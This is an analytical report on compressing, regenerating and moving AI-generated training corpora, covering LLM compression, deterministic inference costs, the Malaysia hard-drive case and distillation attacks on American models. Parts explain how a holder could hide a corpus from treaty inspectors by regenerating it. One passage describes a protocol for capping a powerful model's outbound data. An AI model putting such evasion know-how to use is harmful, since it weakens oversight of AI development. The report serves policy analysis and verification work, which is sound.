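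These statistics ignore context, which gives a language model its advantage. When the researchers compressed film reviews with a one-billion-parameter model, ChatGPT's reviews shrank much more than real ones from IMDb. The gap widened as they increased the preceding text the model could see from 16 tokens to 256. This is probably because the KL term is small. Two language models trained on similar web text tend to make similar predictions about what comes next, and a person's word choices match those predictions less often.

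Larger models compressed text better, and so did specialized ones. Rho-Math-1B, a small model trained on mathematics, compressed the mathematics dataset about as well as a general model 14 times its size. Someone with a corpus on one subject could therefore use a small specialized model and avoid much of the computation a large one requires.

The ratios may be somewhat high because Llama-3.1-8B may have been trained on some of the text it was compressing. Several of the datasets had been public since 2023, and the model came out in 2024. Mao and colleagues don't report a check for this. A newly generated private corpus would not have that advantage, although its holder could compensate by fine-tuning the model on a sample.

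Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning directly in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They sorted a million real conversations between users and chatbots into 50 topics. For each of ten topics, they trained an adapter for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a model without changing its original weights. They then compressed conversations that the adapters had not been trained on.

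The plain model compressed the text to 0.18 of its original size, and the adapter for the matching topic compressed it to 0.09. Adapters for the wrong topics averaged 0.13, so much of the gain came from learning what chatbot conversations look like in general. A router that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone reached 0.10, even though it chose the matching topic only 55% of the time. Program code improved most, from 0.28 to 0.10. On a second collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, the plain model reached 0.17 and matched adapters reached 0.10.

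Converted directly, 0.09 is a ratio of 11x, which looks much worse than the figures from Mao and colleagues because Rinberg and colleagues divide by the size of the text as a list of token numbers rather than as plain text. The list takes about 15 bits per token for Mistral's vocabulary of roughly 32,000 entries, while English plain text takes about 32 bits per token. Gzip also looks poor for this reason. Their main table gives it 0.77, or 1.3x, but 0.77 of 15 bits is about 11.6 bits per token. Compared with 32 bits, that is 2.8x, near the bottom of the range in the table above.

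Multiplying 0.09 by 15 bits gives about 1.4 bits per token, and the study's measurement is 1.37. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 1.37 × 10¹² bits, or 171 GB. The size ranges by topic from 93 GB for role-play to 205 GB for creative writing.

The 171 GB may be slightly too low for a trillion tokens in a modern vocabulary, because Mistral's tokens are shorter. An appendix reports a compressed fraction of 0.44 for gzip on the same topics, apparently relative to plain text. If so, a token in these conversations averaged 3.3 bytes, the matched adapters compressed the text by 19x, and 4 TB of similar text would shrink to about 210 GB. The appendix also states that the adapters' 0.09 holds under either denominator, which can't be right if changing the denominator nearly doubles gzip's figure. The two studies still agree well, since compressing 4 TB by 20x gives 200 GB.

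| Method | Compression ratio | Size of a trillion tokens (4 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.7x to 5.7x | 0.7 to 1.5 TB |
| Zstandard, very high setting | 4.2x to 10x | 0.4 to 1 TB |
| Mistral-7B, no adapter | 10x to 12x | 340 to 410 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6x to 23.8x | 170 to 270 GB |
| Mistral-7B, matched adapter | 19x to 23x | 170 to 210 GB |

The compressing model adds about 15 GB if the holder has to store it, and nothing if it's available for download when needed.

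At 20x compression, the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase would take up about 100 GB, and the generated part of NVIDIA's second release 600 to 650 GB. The 150 billion tokens that might be enough for a model trained at the draft treaty's ceiling would need 30 GB. These figures assume that rephrased web pages compress as well as chat and film reviews, which nobody has tested at this scale. Rephrased pages are full of names, dates and numbers from the original page that a model can't guess. Encyclopedia text had the lowest ratio in the table of datasets, probably for the same reason. But a holder who keeps the original pages, or can download them again, could give the model each page before compressing its rewrite, which should make the rewrite much easier to predict.

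Agent records need different treatment because a log that saves the full input at every step has repeats that are far apart. Gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, and the language models in these experiments used at most a few hundred tokens of context. The history of a long session can reach 400 kilobytes, so both would miss most of the repetition. Zstandard at its high settings searches back 100 megabytes or more and would find it. A holder would do best to remove the repeats first and compress the remaining transcript with a model.

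None of these ratios apply to stored logits, because all the experiments compressed text.

### Lossy methods

Lossy compression discards some of the original data. In photographs the lost detail is usually too fine to notice, but in text the words themselves change. Whether the compressed corpus can still substitute for the original depends on what a student model would have learned from the lost words.

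Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, solve 90 contest mathematics problems, then asked it to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer. Compressing the original solutions with Mistral-7B reduced them to 0.073 of their original size. Compressing the rewritten solutions brought this down to 0.039, or 0.034 when they generated ten rewrites and kept the smallest. The rewritten text was about four times shorter, but this only about halved the compressed size because the rewriting removed the most predictable phrases, such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which already took almost no space when compressed.

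Choosing the most compressible solutions reduced answer accuracy by at most a few percentage points. But the accuracy of the final answer is only part of what matters in a training corpus. The small reasoning sets in the s1 and LIMO experiments improved models by showing them how to reason at length, and a rewrite that keeps just enough to infer the answer would remove that extended reasoning. No experiment in the study trained a student model on the shortened text, so its value as training data is unknown.

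The same study's main result is a much smaller compressed size, as low as 0.0006 of the original, achieved with a protocol modeled on twenty questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and writes ten yes/no questions about its own attempt, such as whether it has applied a tax rate to the right items. Opus answers each with one bit, and Haiku revises its attempt. Both sides can run Haiku, so only the ten answers have to pass between them. The researchers suggest using the protocol to keep a powerful model under a tight limit on outbound data.

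The method doesn't work for storing a corpus, because it produces Haiku's own second attempt rather than the large model's text. Saving ten bits for each of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion documents would take only 1.7 GB, but decoding them would give Haiku's versions of the documents with some mistakes corrected. Even the corrections depended only partly on the ten bits. On a set of school mathematics problems that Haiku had failed and at least one larger model had solved, the protocol fixed 23% of the answers when Opus answered Haiku's questions and 19% when Haiku answered them itself. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, it fixed 8%, against 6.5% for Haiku alone. Opus was also given the correct answers in these tests, which the writer of a new corpus often wouldn't have.

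### The price of unpacking

A file compressed with a language model can be decompressed only with the same model. According to *Waiting to Decompress*, by Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues, the weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, and every processing step down to the floating-point arithmetic must match. The batch size, the number of texts a chip processes at once, must also stay fixed. Changing it changes the shape of the matrices the chip multiplies, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the results.

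Tiny differences matter because the decoder relies on its own earlier output. If a slice boundary moves slightly and the stored number lands on the wrong side of it, the decoder picks a wrong token, feeds it back into the model and produces nonsense from there on. According to Rinberg and colleagues, many earlier studies missed the problem because they compressed and decompressed on a single machine. One remedy is to restart the coder at regular intervals so that an error ruins only one block. Another is PMATIC, which stores a few extra bits to realign the encoder and decoder. Rinberg and colleagues still consider robust compression across different machines an open problem. For now, the safest approach is to decompress on the same type of chip and with the same software used for compression, which is easy for someone storing their own corpus and harder for someone sending it to others.

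Slow speed is the larger drawback. Compression researchers mostly ignored speed until 2026, when two studies measured it using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters. Kipf and colleagues reached 57.5 KiB per second on one NVIDIA L40S chip, with a compression ratio of about 7.8x on Wikipedia text. They split the text into chunks that can be decoded independently and processed 256 of them at a time. Letting the model see 1,024 preceding tokens instead of 128 raised the ratio only to 8.0x and cut the speed by more than half.

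Adams, Neubauer and colleagues (2026), in *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes*, report a maximum of 181 kB per second at 7.17x compression on an NVIDIA A100. A straightforward program spent 97% of its time on arithmetic coding and very little on the model. Calculating only the slice for the true next token, instead of all the slices, made the program 19 times faster. Most of the tables show about 35 kB per second for the improved program, but two show about 480 kB per second, well above the stated maximum.

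The table converts these speeds into the time one chip would need for the 4 TB of text in a trillion tokens.

| Measurement | Speed | Chip-hours for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues, typical | 35 kB/s | 32,000 |
| Kipf and colleagues, best setting | 57.5 KiB/s | 19,000 |
| Adams and colleagues, stated maximum | 181 kB/s | 6,100 |
| Adams and colleagues, fastest table entry | 480 kB/s | 2,300 |

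These speeds are all for compression, and decompression could be slower. The 19-fold improvement depends on knowing the next token in advance, which is possible only when compressing. The program used by Kipf and colleagues processes one token at a time for both compression and decompression, so its speed is probably the better guide. However, that speed covers only running the model, not the coding. If decompression took 19,000 chip-hours, a hundred chips would need about eight days. At the rental price of $0.804 an hour that Kipf and colleagues give for the L40S machine, this would cost around $15,000, and compressing the text would cost about the same.

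The 19,000 chip-hours are for unpacking a file of about 500 GB, because a half-billion-parameter model compresses by 7x to 8x, at least on human text. Getting the file down to 200 GB takes a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, unpacking would take about 300,000 chip-hours, or nearly two weeks on 1,000 chips. That is probably too high, since a larger model makes better use of the chip. As a lower limit, running an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 billion FLOP per token, or 1.6 × 10²² FLOP for a trillion tokens, which an A100 at its full rated speed would finish in about 14,000 hours. Actual decoding would run well below the rated speed, so 50,000 to 300,000 A100-hours is a reasonable range. The A100 dates from 2020, and newer chips would reduce the time several-fold.

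Unpacking the corpus would take far more computing than opening an ordinary file, but much less than the training run that would follow. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take roughly two million A100-hours if the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. Unpacking would add between 2% and 15%. Like generating text, it would not count as training under the draft treaty. A holder could also spread out the computing by unpacking each part of the corpus shortly before training on it.

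There is no financial reason to compress the corpus with a language model. At the $240 per TiB per year that Kipf and colleagues assume for cloud storage, storing 4 TB uncompressed would cost about $870 a year. They calculate that compressing with a language model takes 10 years to pay for itself compared with storing plain text, and 120 years compared with using an ordinary compressor, although they think falling hardware costs could make it worthwhile within a decade. In tests by Adams and colleagues, Zstandard processed 587 MB per second at a setting that gave 3.1x compression, fast enough to compress 4 TB in about two hours. Slower settings would bring the corpus below 1 TB without an AI chip. Compressing it further, to 200 GB, makes sense only for someone with a very small device or a very slow connection, and with access to many chips at the other end.

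## Regenerating a corpus instead of storing it

A compressed file of generated text mainly records the sampling program's random choices, but the holder of a corpus doesn't need to store even those. Computers usually get random numbers from a formula that starts from a short number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A holder who keeps the seed, the model's weights, the prompts and the settings could therefore delete the text and regenerate it by running the model again.

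### Why a second run can differ

Mao and colleagues justify compressing generated text on the grounds that "even with the same prompt and model, exact re-generation remains infeasible." That was a fair description of ordinary practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The program always chose the most likely token, without random sampling, yet it produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in Queens and eight in New York City.

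Baker and colleagues list six reasons why a second run might differ from the first, and a fix for each.

| Source of variation | Why the output changes | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The program picks tokens with random numbers | Record the seeds and reuse them |
| Expert routing | Some models send a text to different parts of the network depending on what else the chip is processing | Rerun whole batches, not single texts |
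| Order of addition | Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the sum | Use whole-number arithmetic, or a system that always adds in the same order |
| Overflow | Some systems cap totals that are too large, which also makes the order matter | Let totals wrap around instead |
| Rounding rules | Two machines round the same division differently | Use one rule on both |
| Hardware errors | A fault changes a stored value | Redo computations that give very different results |

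The 80 different answers arose because the computer added the same numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,250 gives 1,254, which rounds back to 1,250, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,250 plus 8 rounds to 1,260. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on the batch size, the number of requests processed together. On a public server, the batch size changes with the number of other users. Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical.

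The rounding differences are tiny and seldom change which token the program picks, but one changed token can change the text that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two versions of a text typically matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately, because the model was now continuing a different text.

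### How well the fixes work

Developers adopted the fixed-order routines quickly. LMSYS announced a version for SGLang, a widely used inference program, later the same month in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The routines are slower because the fixed order prevents the chip from dividing up the work in the fastest way. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 with a better attention routine. Gond and colleagues measured a 56% drop in SGLang's output in one test. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, notes the Chinese developer DeepSeek's claim that the routines it built for its V4 model add minimal overhead, so some of the slowdown probably comes from immature software.

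Another approach is to keep the fast routines and control the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. It also ties the random numbers to the request, so that sampling gives the same result wherever the request sits in the batch. This was 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order routines. In tests with random sampling on three large models, every output matched. These outputs were at most eight tokens long, which makes the test weak, since the Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens. However, the paper also gives a step-by-step proof.

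Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, runs the software unmodified and records what it did. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever five things stayed the same: the chip model, the exact weights, the way the model was split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Different physical chips of the same model also gave identical results. The tests included mixture-of-experts models, among them Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the two main generators of NVIDIA's second release.

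Storing a model's weights as whole numbers doesn't guarantee repeatability unless the arithmetic also uses whole numbers, which complicates the advice from Baker and colleagues to use whole numbers. The only truly random behavior Cankaya found was in certain routines for models with whole-number weights. These routines convert the weights back to floating-point numbers and then add partial results in whatever order the cores finish.

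Exact repetition is still fragile. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular inference program, by comparing the models' scores bit by bit. Three of four configurations matched throughout with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches with Gemma 3 4B in every kind of test, including tests that split the prompt into different pieces. Many of these mismatches would not change the chosen token, but over a trillion tokens some would. The researchers' own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. None of these methods makes results agree after a change of software. Cankaya measured differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between two versions of NVIDIA's software.

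Exact regeneration is easier for someone generating a corpus than for someone running a public server, because the corpus producer has no outside users and decides which prompts run together. Even a log of every batch size would be small. At 256 texts per batch, a trillion tokens take about four billion steps, and two bytes per step come to 8 GB. Exact regeneration is now infeasible mainly for text whose producer kept no such records or whose model is unavailable. Six of the eight datasets that Mao and colleagues compressed came from OpenAI models whose weights outsiders don't have. For a producer who planned ahead, exact regeneration looks feasible, although none of these studies tried it on a whole corpus.

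### Whether the text has to be identical

A regenerated corpus has to be as good for training a student model as the original, but its sentences can differ. Rinberg and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose users want a good answer rather than a particular wording. A second run with new seeds draws tokens from the same probabilities as the first, so it should produce a corpus with about the same training value.

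The evidence that a regenerated corpus would train models about as well as the original is indirect. Niklaus and colleagues trained small models 72 times with different starting weights and data orders. Scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points, while adding generated text raised them by about 5 points. They didn't regenerate the text between runs, but a fresh sample of billions of tokens from the same model seems unlikely to affect scores more than those changes did.

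Changing the generating model matters more. Niklaus and colleagues gave the same four prompts to six models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the student models trained on the results had average scores from 14.49 to 16.55. Of 10,000 word problems written by the Qwen model, 7,619 began with the same word, while the best generator, SmolLM2, used 1,897 different openings. A holder who plans to regenerate a corpus should therefore keep the original model, or at least test any replacement.

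Exact repetition saves a lot of computing when a developer has discarded most of what the model wrote. Suppose one in 20 attempts at a proof passes an automatic check. With new seeds, the holder would have to generate about 20 attempts for every proof kept. Storing the seeds of the successful attempts and rerunning only those would take about a twentieth of the computing.

Agent records are harder to regenerate because much of their content came from outside the model. Search results and web pages change, so the holder would need to store the tool output or preserve the model's whole working environment. Customer conversations have the same problem because people wrote the prompts.

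Stored logits are the easiest data to do without. Logits for a trillion tokens might take up 250 TB, but anyone with the 4 TB of text and the teacher's weights can recompute them during training. The teacher only has to process the text, which is 10 to 100 times more efficient than generating it, according to Gond and colleagues. Small rounding differences don't matter because the text is fixed and only the last digits of the logits change.

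### The recipe for a rephrased corpus

Rephrased web pages take especially little storage to regenerate, because the longest part of each prompt is a page that anyone can download. For example, Niklaus and colleagues made FinePhrase by applying four prompts to pages from FineWeb, a public web collection, with SmolLM2, an open model of 1.7 billion parameters. They published the prompts and the code. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 3.4 GB. If each page went through all four prompts, there were about 340 million pages, and a 16-byte identifier for each would add 5.4 GB. The total is under 10 GB, compared with 1.9 TB for the text and about 100 GB for a compressed copy. As long as the weights and pages stay online, a holder needs to store only a few kilobytes of instructions.

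Regeneration saves less space when the generator is larger. Llama 3.3 70B, which wrote the 400 billion tokens of REWIRE, has 140 GB of weights, while the text would take up about 80 GB if compressed 20x. Regenerating it would save space only if the holder could download the weights later or had another reason to keep them. Regeneration also fails if the source pages disappear, and someone who rewrote private documents would have to store those documents.

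### What regeneration costs

The computing time follows from one division:

chip-seconds = tokens / (tokens per second per chip)

Niklaus and colleagues measured about 9,200 tokens per second on each NVIDIA H100 chip when they generated FinePhrase. At that rate, regenerating the corpus's 486 billion tokens would take about 14,700 chip-hours, or six days on the 100 chips they used. It would cost about $29,000 at $2 per chip-hour, the price that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100.

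The rate depends mostly on the size of the generator. Niklaus and colleagues also list the H100 time for three earlier corpora, and the last column below scales each figure to a trillion tokens.

| Corpus | Generator | Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours | Chip-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2 1.7B | 9,200 | 14,700 | 30,000 |
| SYNTH | A fine-tuned model | 5,600 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
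| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | under 700 | over 10,000 | over 400,000 |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 320 | 352,000 | 880,000 |

These rates are for ordinary generation, with no attempt at exact repetition. The fixed-order routines would multiply the time by 1.6 at the rate Thinking Machines Lab measured, and by almost four in the worst case Zhao and colleagues report. Generating a trillion tokens in the style of FinePhrase would then take between 50,000 and 115,000 chip-hours, about the same order of magnitude as unpacking a file compressed with a language model. A holder who accepted equivalent text instead of an exact copy would avoid the extra time.

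A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 H100-hours if the chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. Generating the 600 billion tokens such a run might use would take another 18,000 hours with a generator like SmolLM2, or 2.6% more. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, it would take about 530,000 hours, three-quarters as much as the training. Regeneration therefore takes little compute for rephrased text but a lot for text that needs a strong model. Storage is so cheap that saving money is never a good reason to delete a corpus, even one that takes little compute to regenerate.

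### Trading a stored file for visible computing

A holder would delete the text so that an inspector would find nothing. They could also regenerate the corpus in pieces during training and delete each piece after use, so that the full file never existed at one time. A rule against keeping generated text would hardly restrict someone who still had the model, the prompts and enough chips.

Anyone who regenerates a corpus instead of storing it depends on AI chips, which are easier to monitor than hard drives. If an agreement only checks that chips are doing inference, regeneration would not violate it, and the amount of inference isn't conspicuous. Cankaya cites traffic of about two trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that forwards users' requests to many models. About a tenth of that is model output, so a trillion generated tokens equal roughly five days of the service's output.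 If the agreement also limits the amount of inference or requires a record of its purpose, regeneration uses up part of the allowance or has to appear in the record. A stored corpus avoids both, because its owner has already done the inference, perhaps before the agreement began. Stored text is most valuable where regeneration is hardest, as with the output of an expensive or withdrawn model, heavily filtered traces, and agent records.

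Exact repetition may be more useful to inspectors than to anyone hiding a corpus. An inspector with Cankaya's five items and the seeds could rerun part of a declared workload and expect every bit to match, so a cheater couldn't blame a discrepancy on rounding. The inspector might not need the same chips, since Cankaya's software reproduced the internal results of four NVIDIA chip models on ordinary processors.

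## Moving a corpus across a border

A stored corpus is useful only where there are chips to train on it, and those chips may be in another country. The holder can send the text over a network or carry it on physical media. Either method can move a trillion tokens in a few days at most, and often much less.

### Sending it over a network

The time for a network transfer is:

seconds = 8 × bytes / usable bits per second

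The 8 converts bytes to bits. Usable bandwidth is the speed the sender actually gets, which can be well below the connection's rated speed because other traffic shares the line and the sender has to resend lost data. The times in the table assume the full stated speed throughout.

| What moves | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GB (a trillion tokens compressed with a language model) | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 16 seconds |
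| 4 TB (a trillion tokens of plain text) | 3.7 days | 8.9 hours | 53 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 80 TB (the training data in the Malaysia case below) | 74 days | 7.4 days | 18 hours | 1.8 hours |

Home broadband often reaches 100 Mbit/s, many offices have 1 Gbit/s, and data centers commonly have 10 Gbit/s or more. A trillion tokens of plain text would cross an office connection overnight. Ordinary compression at a very high setting would cut that to between one and two hours. Compressing with a language model would save only about another hour, and unpacking the file would take much longer than that.

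A sender with no deadline could transfer 4 TB over a year at about 1 Mbit/s, roughly the rate of a low-quality video call. That would be a tiny share of the data leaving a large data center over its network connections.

Stored logits take much longer to transfer. A file with 64 scores per token for a trillion tokens (256 TB) would take 24 days at 1 Gbit/s or 2.4 days at 10 Gbit/s. The 8.2 PB of hidden states from Qwen3-8B would take more than a week at 100 Gbit/s.

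### Carrying it on drives, tapes or cards

The next table lists large examples of four storage media that makers were selling or shipping by 2025. The largest products of 2026 should hold at least as much. The weights and prices are approximate 2025 figures, and flash memory prices can change a lot within a year. The tape capacity is the uncompressed figure from TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem*.

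| Medium | Capacity | Weight | Price | Needed for 4 TB | Needed for 80 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drive, 3.5-inch | 36 TB | 0.7 kg | about $600 for a 30 TB model | 1 | 3 |
| Solid-state drive for data centers | 122 TB | 0.2 kg | over $10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| LTO-10 tape | 30 TB | under 0.3 kg | a few hundred dollars | 1 | 3 |
| microSD card | 2 TB | under 1 g | a few hundred dollars | 2 | 40 |

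Two fingernail-sized memory cards can hold a trillion tokens of plain text, and one would be enough after ordinary compression. Tape is the least convenient of the four storage media because it needs a special machine to read and write it. TechRadar suggests this is why couriers prefer hard drives.

Copying adds time at both ends of the trip. A large hard drive writes about 250 MB per second, so 4 TB takes four and a half hours and a full 36 TB takes 40. If copying and travel take two days in total, a courier with 80 TB matches a network connection with 3.7 Gbit/s of usable bandwidth. The same trip with 4 TB matches only 185 Mbit/s, and with 200 GB about 9 Mbit/s. A courier therefore makes sense for video collections and large sets of logits, but for text it saves time only when the connection is slow. Someone might still prefer a courier to avoid leaving a record on a network.

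### The drives flown to Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025, describes the best-documented case of someone carrying training data across a border. In early March of that year, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The 60 drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the report does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. US rules kept such chips out of China, so the company took its data to Malaysia and planned to bring the trained model home.

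The engineers chose to fly because they thought sending the data over the internet could take months, which implies a slow connection. Moving 80 TB in two months requires about 120 Mbit/s of usable bandwidth, while a steady 1 Gbit/s would have finished in a week. At 120 Mbit/s, a trillion tokens of plain text would have taken three days and a compressed copy less than four hours, so the company would have had little reason to fly a text corpus.

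Before the flight, the engineers spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left China. They divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid raising suspicion at Malaysian customs. On a trip the previous year, they had carried all their drives in one suitcase.

The developer had first used the same data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia and its vendors then began checking more strictly who was using the chips. Late that year the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which the two companies thought might draw less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

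The engineers returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the trained model's parameters. At 120 Mbit/s, 500 GB would take about nine hours to send, so they could easily have sent the results over the network, though not the training data.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded on June 18 that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry said data centers were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. It also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods they control. Bernama's *MITI Probes Alleged Breach Involving Nvidia-powered AI Chips* adds that the ministry did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law. China's foreign ministry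 said it required Chinese firms to follow local laws and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China.

The rules that followed covered chips and the data centers that use them. On July 14, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country (The Star, *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips*, 2025). In November 2026, after the United States had tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia, a Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that the government had directed local data centers with advanced chips to follow interim US rules (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026). A chip permit would not have affected what the engineers carried in their luggage, and the data center rules could affect a similar project only through the servers it rents.

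### How 80 TB became 4.8 PB

The Journal gave 80 TB as the combined contents of "the drives," and Zuhair's *After smuggling chips Chinese engineers now sneak hard drives into Malaysia* read the figure the same way. Several outlets that retold the story overstated the amount by a factor of 60. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* put 80 TB on each of the 60 drives, for a total of about 4.8 PB, and TechRadar repeated that total.

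The capacity of hard drives at the time supports the smaller number. If 60 drives shared 80 TB, each would hold about 1.3 TB, an ordinary size. The largest hard drives shipping in mid-2025 held about 36 TB, less than half the 80 TB per drive that the larger figure requires. Some solid-state drives held more than 80 TB, but the Journal wrote of hard drives, and 60 of those solid-state drives would have cost more than $600,000.

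The report doesn't explain why the company used 60 small drives when three large ones would have been enough. One possible reason is speed, because engineers copying to many drives at once can fill 60 small ones in a few hours, while three large ones would take more than a day. The company might also have used drives it already had.

Tom's Hardware also changed the motive by adding that the engineers wanted to avoid the attention an online transfer would attract. In the Journal's account, they flew to save time and wanted to avoid attention at customs.

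The 80 TB consisted of tables, images and video, which take up far more space than text for a given amount of training, so the case is not evidence about generated text. The same volume of text would have been about 20 trillion tokens, as many as NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model processed in its whole training run. At 1.3 TB per drive, a trillion tokens of generated text would have fitted on three of the 60 drives.

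### Generated text taken from American models

The largest reported movement of generated text between countries happened over ordinary internet connections, a few thousand tokens at a time. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The Chinese government has rejected the accusations.

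Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A later Anthropic report attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the totals.

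If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, which is an assumption, they would total 46 billion tokens, or about 184 GB of plain text. Transferring that over the three months would take an average of about 185 kbit/s, roughly the rate of streaming music. The whole collection would fit on a cheap memory card. It would be around nine thousand times the size of the s1 training set.

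Anthropic found these transfers because the text came from its own servers and it could connect the accounts that requested it. A provider can no longer track the text this way once somebody else holds it. Anthropic alleges that another Chinese company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes purchases of conversation logs from legitimate accounts as hard to stop. Neither source gives the size of the purchased logs.

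### The breach at Mercor

Mercor, an American company, hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library that connects applications to AI services. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l'IA menacés après une fuite* reports that the infected versions were available for only 40 minutes. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected.

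The only figure for the amount stolen comes from Lapsus$, an extortion group that claimed to have up to 4 TB of Mercor's data and published samples on its leak site. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about the claim. Clubic reports that the group offered for sale 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database and about 3 TB of recorded video interviews. By that list, roughly three-quarters of the data was video and little was training text.

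Unconfirmed reports said the thieves had also taken datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* says it is unclear how much annotated training data or how many trade secrets leaked, and gives a reported price of $1 million for nonexclusive use. Mercor pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer who got even a modest share of its datasets would have paid very little for them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

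The public learned the claimed size because the thieves wanted money and advertised what they had. A group that stole a corpus to train on it would have had no reason to announce the theft.

### Data sold openly

Much training data crosses borders in legal sales. In late 2026, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimated that American vendors were selling roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers. Some of it is reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with rules for grading a model's attempts. The investigation used data its researchers had obtained, press reports and an anonymous source at a Chinese company to identify at least nine American sellers, including Mercor. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia to win more clients, including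 Chinese developers.

No published figures give the size of this trade in bytes. Spending is a poor measure of size, since a small environment that experts spent months designing can cost more than terabytes of ordinary text. Even for lawful sales by well-known companies, outsiders had to piece together who was buying.

Public releases move more text than any of the reported thefts. NVIDIA's collection contains 6.6 trillion tokens, at least 3 trillion of them model-generated. Anyone with a 1 Gbit/s connection can download it in less than two and a half days, or faster if the files are compressed.

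A court-supervised bankruptcy sale can reveal details of a data transfer that a private sale would not. Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026) describes how Spirit Airlines, an insolvent American carrier, put its internal records up for sale, including 80,000 email accounts, 500 million internal messages and 20.6 million files. Google offered $10 million, and Micro1, a data vendor, bid higher. The flight attendants' union objected in court, and the sale is on hold. The case is only a partial parallel, because people wrote these records and the reported sale involved no border. Infobae also reports that brokers offer other companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for similar archives, and those deals have no court record.

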